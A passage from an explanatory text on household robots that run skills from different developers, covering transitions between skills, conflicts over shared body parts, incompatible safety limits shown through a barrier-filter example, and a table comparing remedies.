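One solution is to train the skills to fit each other. The humanoid in *PingpongDuo* (2026) plays table tennis doubles on a real court. The researchers trained its footwork from the postures a swing leaves it in, and its swing from postures that occur during footwork, so it never has to return to a standard pose. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) similarly trains each later skill from states where the earlier one finished successfully.

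Robot stores can rarely do this, because the two developers may never have heard of each other. The order in which two skills run also matters, so twenty skills make 380 ordered pairs (20 × 19), and a twenty-first would add 40 more.

Other methods leave the skills unchanged and adjust the transition between them. *AtomBridge* (2026) inserts a movement that brings the robot from where one task ended to a position from which the next can begin. *SkillWeave* (2026) has the first skill generate several final movements and picks those that end closest to the starting positions in the second skill's training data. This requires the second skill's developer to share some of that data with the host.

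*Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier methods wait for the first skill to finish before starting the next. In a home, someone may interrupt a skill at any moment, which may leave the robot in a position that no developer planned for. The team trained a single policy, called a bridge, to connect skills, using recordings of human movement with sections cut out. The bridge takes Unitree's G1 from walking into a jump without stopping and needs no retraining when the set of skills changes.

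They also combined two skills on a wheeled robot, a fast straight drive and a tight turn. The turn is safe at the speed used in training but rolls the robot over if it begins at full driving speed, so the bridge has to slow the robot first. So far the only evidence for all of this is videos, with no success rates.

The simplest alternative is to stop the robot before every switch. Gigliotti and colleagues object that this wastes momentum, which is a real loss for a robot that jumps while running. A household robot seldom needs momentum, so its host should normally make it stop, put down whatever it is holding and return to a standard posture before starting the next skill. This would have fixed the problem with the soda-can arm, but it doesn't help when a cup or a parcel is in the wrong place.

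### Two skills at once

Skills that run at the same time can send opposite commands to the same device. Celik, Tan and McDaniel, who built a smart-home monitor called IoTGuard in 2019, give the example of one app opening the water valve for the fire sprinklers while another closes it after detecting a leak.

A robot has only one body, so such conflicts are easy to create. Colledanchise and Natale consider a robot that follows a person. One behaviour steers the robot and, when the robot gets lost, turns its head to look for landmarks. The other turns the head to keep the person in view. Each works alone, but when they run together, they give the head conflicting commands.

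Averaging the commands of two skills can be worse than following either one. If one skill steers left around a chair and the other steers right, the average sends the robot straight into it. Gigliotti and colleagues note that a blend of skills is not guaranteed to work in states where each skill works alone, and that the problem gets harder when both skills control the same joints.

A fixed order of priority avoids the average, but someone has to rank every skill against every other, including ones that don't exist yet. Colledanchise and Natale instead have each behaviour declare which parts of the robot it uses, and the host gives it sole use of them. They tested this on three real robots. A household host should give a skill everything it needs at once. Otherwise "clear the table" could hold the arms and wait for the head while another skill held the head and waited for the arms, and neither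 could ever proceed.

### Safety limits that cannot all be met

Skills can also bring safety limits that contradict each other. Suppose a skill that carries glasses requires the host to keep the robot at least 0.5 m from walls, and another requires at least 0.5 m from people. If the robot is in a 0.8 m gap between a wall and a person, it can't satisfy both limits, because staying 0.5 m from the person leaves it at most 0.3 m from the wall.

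The conflict can begin before the robot has broken either limit. Let $w$ be the width of the gap, $x$ the robot's distance from the wall and $v$ its speed towards the person, who is walking towards the wall at speed $u$. A barrier filter of the kind described earlier, which lets a safety margin shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, allows only speeds that meet both conditions:

$$v \ge -\alpha\,(x - 0.5) \qquad\text{and}\qquad v \le \alpha\,(w - x - 0.5) - u$$

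Some speed satisfies both only if

$$w \ge 1 + \frac{u}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, the gap must be at least 1 m wide if the person stands still and 1.5 m if the person walks at 0.5 m/s. If the person is walking at that speed and the gap is 1.4 m, a robot in the middle is 0.7 m from both the wall and the person. It meets both limits, but the filter already rejects every command. The robot may still be able to leave the gap sideways, but in a narrow hallway it could have to travel a long way to do so.

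*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that with several safety requirements and motors of limited strength, a filter may have a solution in only some of the robot's possible states. Engineers often add slack, which lets the filter break a limit slightly with a penalty for doing so. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the filter then always finds a command but no longer guarantees safety.

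For some sets of limits, mathematicians can prove that there is always a command that satisfies them all. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves this for upper and lower bounds on the same quantity, provided the bounds are built in a particular way. Such proofs help a robot maker who chooses all the limits in advance, but not a host that receives new limits with every download.

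The host should therefore rank the limits, putting people first, then walls, then the robot's own paintwork. In the 0.8 m gap, the robot would stay 0.5 m from the person and move to within 0.3 m of the wall. The host could also check for conflicts when the family installs a skill. It can compare the combined distances with the width of the narrowest hallway on its map of the home, and ask for a decision before the robot meets someone there.

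### Which remedies are worth the cost

| Remedy | Cost | What it covers and misses | Tested on robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill at a time | Little to build, but the robot can't talk to a courier with one skill while carrying a parcel with another | Prevents competing commands. Misses whatever a skill leaves behind | Reachy Mini already works this way |
| Arbitration by the host | Every skill has to declare the body parts it uses, and some have to wait | Handles competing commands, and conflicting limits if the host ranks them. Misses leftovers | Yes, sole use of body parts on three real robots |
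| Declared start and end conditions | Developers have to measure them, and the host has to check them | Covers handovers, but only for conditions that someone thought to list | Yes, on the juggling arm, where one team wrote every controller. Only proposed for skills by strangers |
| Testing common pairs | Robot time, repeated after updates | Can find effects nobody predicted, but only in the pairs and rooms tested | Researchers have tested chains of their own skills. Only proposed for stores |
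| Monitoring the whole robot and room | Constant sensing, and a written rule for each harm | Works for any number of skills in any order. Misses harms that have no rule or that the sensors can't detect | IoTSafe did this in a smart home. The book's authors tested a battery guard on a simulated robot |

Running one skill at a time is the obvious starting point for a family robot, because it has almost no downside and prevents every conflict over the arms, head and wheels. "Look in while away" could run alongside another skill if it only reads the camera and never moves it.

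Objects that a skill leaves behind need a further safeguard. When a skill stops, the host could compare the room with how it looked before the skill started and deal with anything new on the floor. It could then check the next skill's declared start conditions, and if one isn't met, fix it or ask the family. The first step would catch the parcel in the hallway, even if neither developer had thought about parcels. Nobody appears to have tested such a routine with skills from different developers.

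Testing makes sense for the few pairs that many families use. Testing ten ordered pairs 1,000 times each, at ten minutes a run, would take ten robots about a week. Stores don't know yet which pairs those are, because that depends on which skills families install and the order they use them in. The host could count the handovers on each robot and send the store only the totals.

Of the remedies discussed here, only monitoring can respond to a combination nobody foresaw, provided a rule covers the resulting harm. However, Ozmen and colleagues warn that a monitor that prevents a door from unlocking could do so during a fire. A robot that stops because the hallway looks unfamiliar may likewise block the way out, so the monitor needs a rule for where the robot should stop as well as when.
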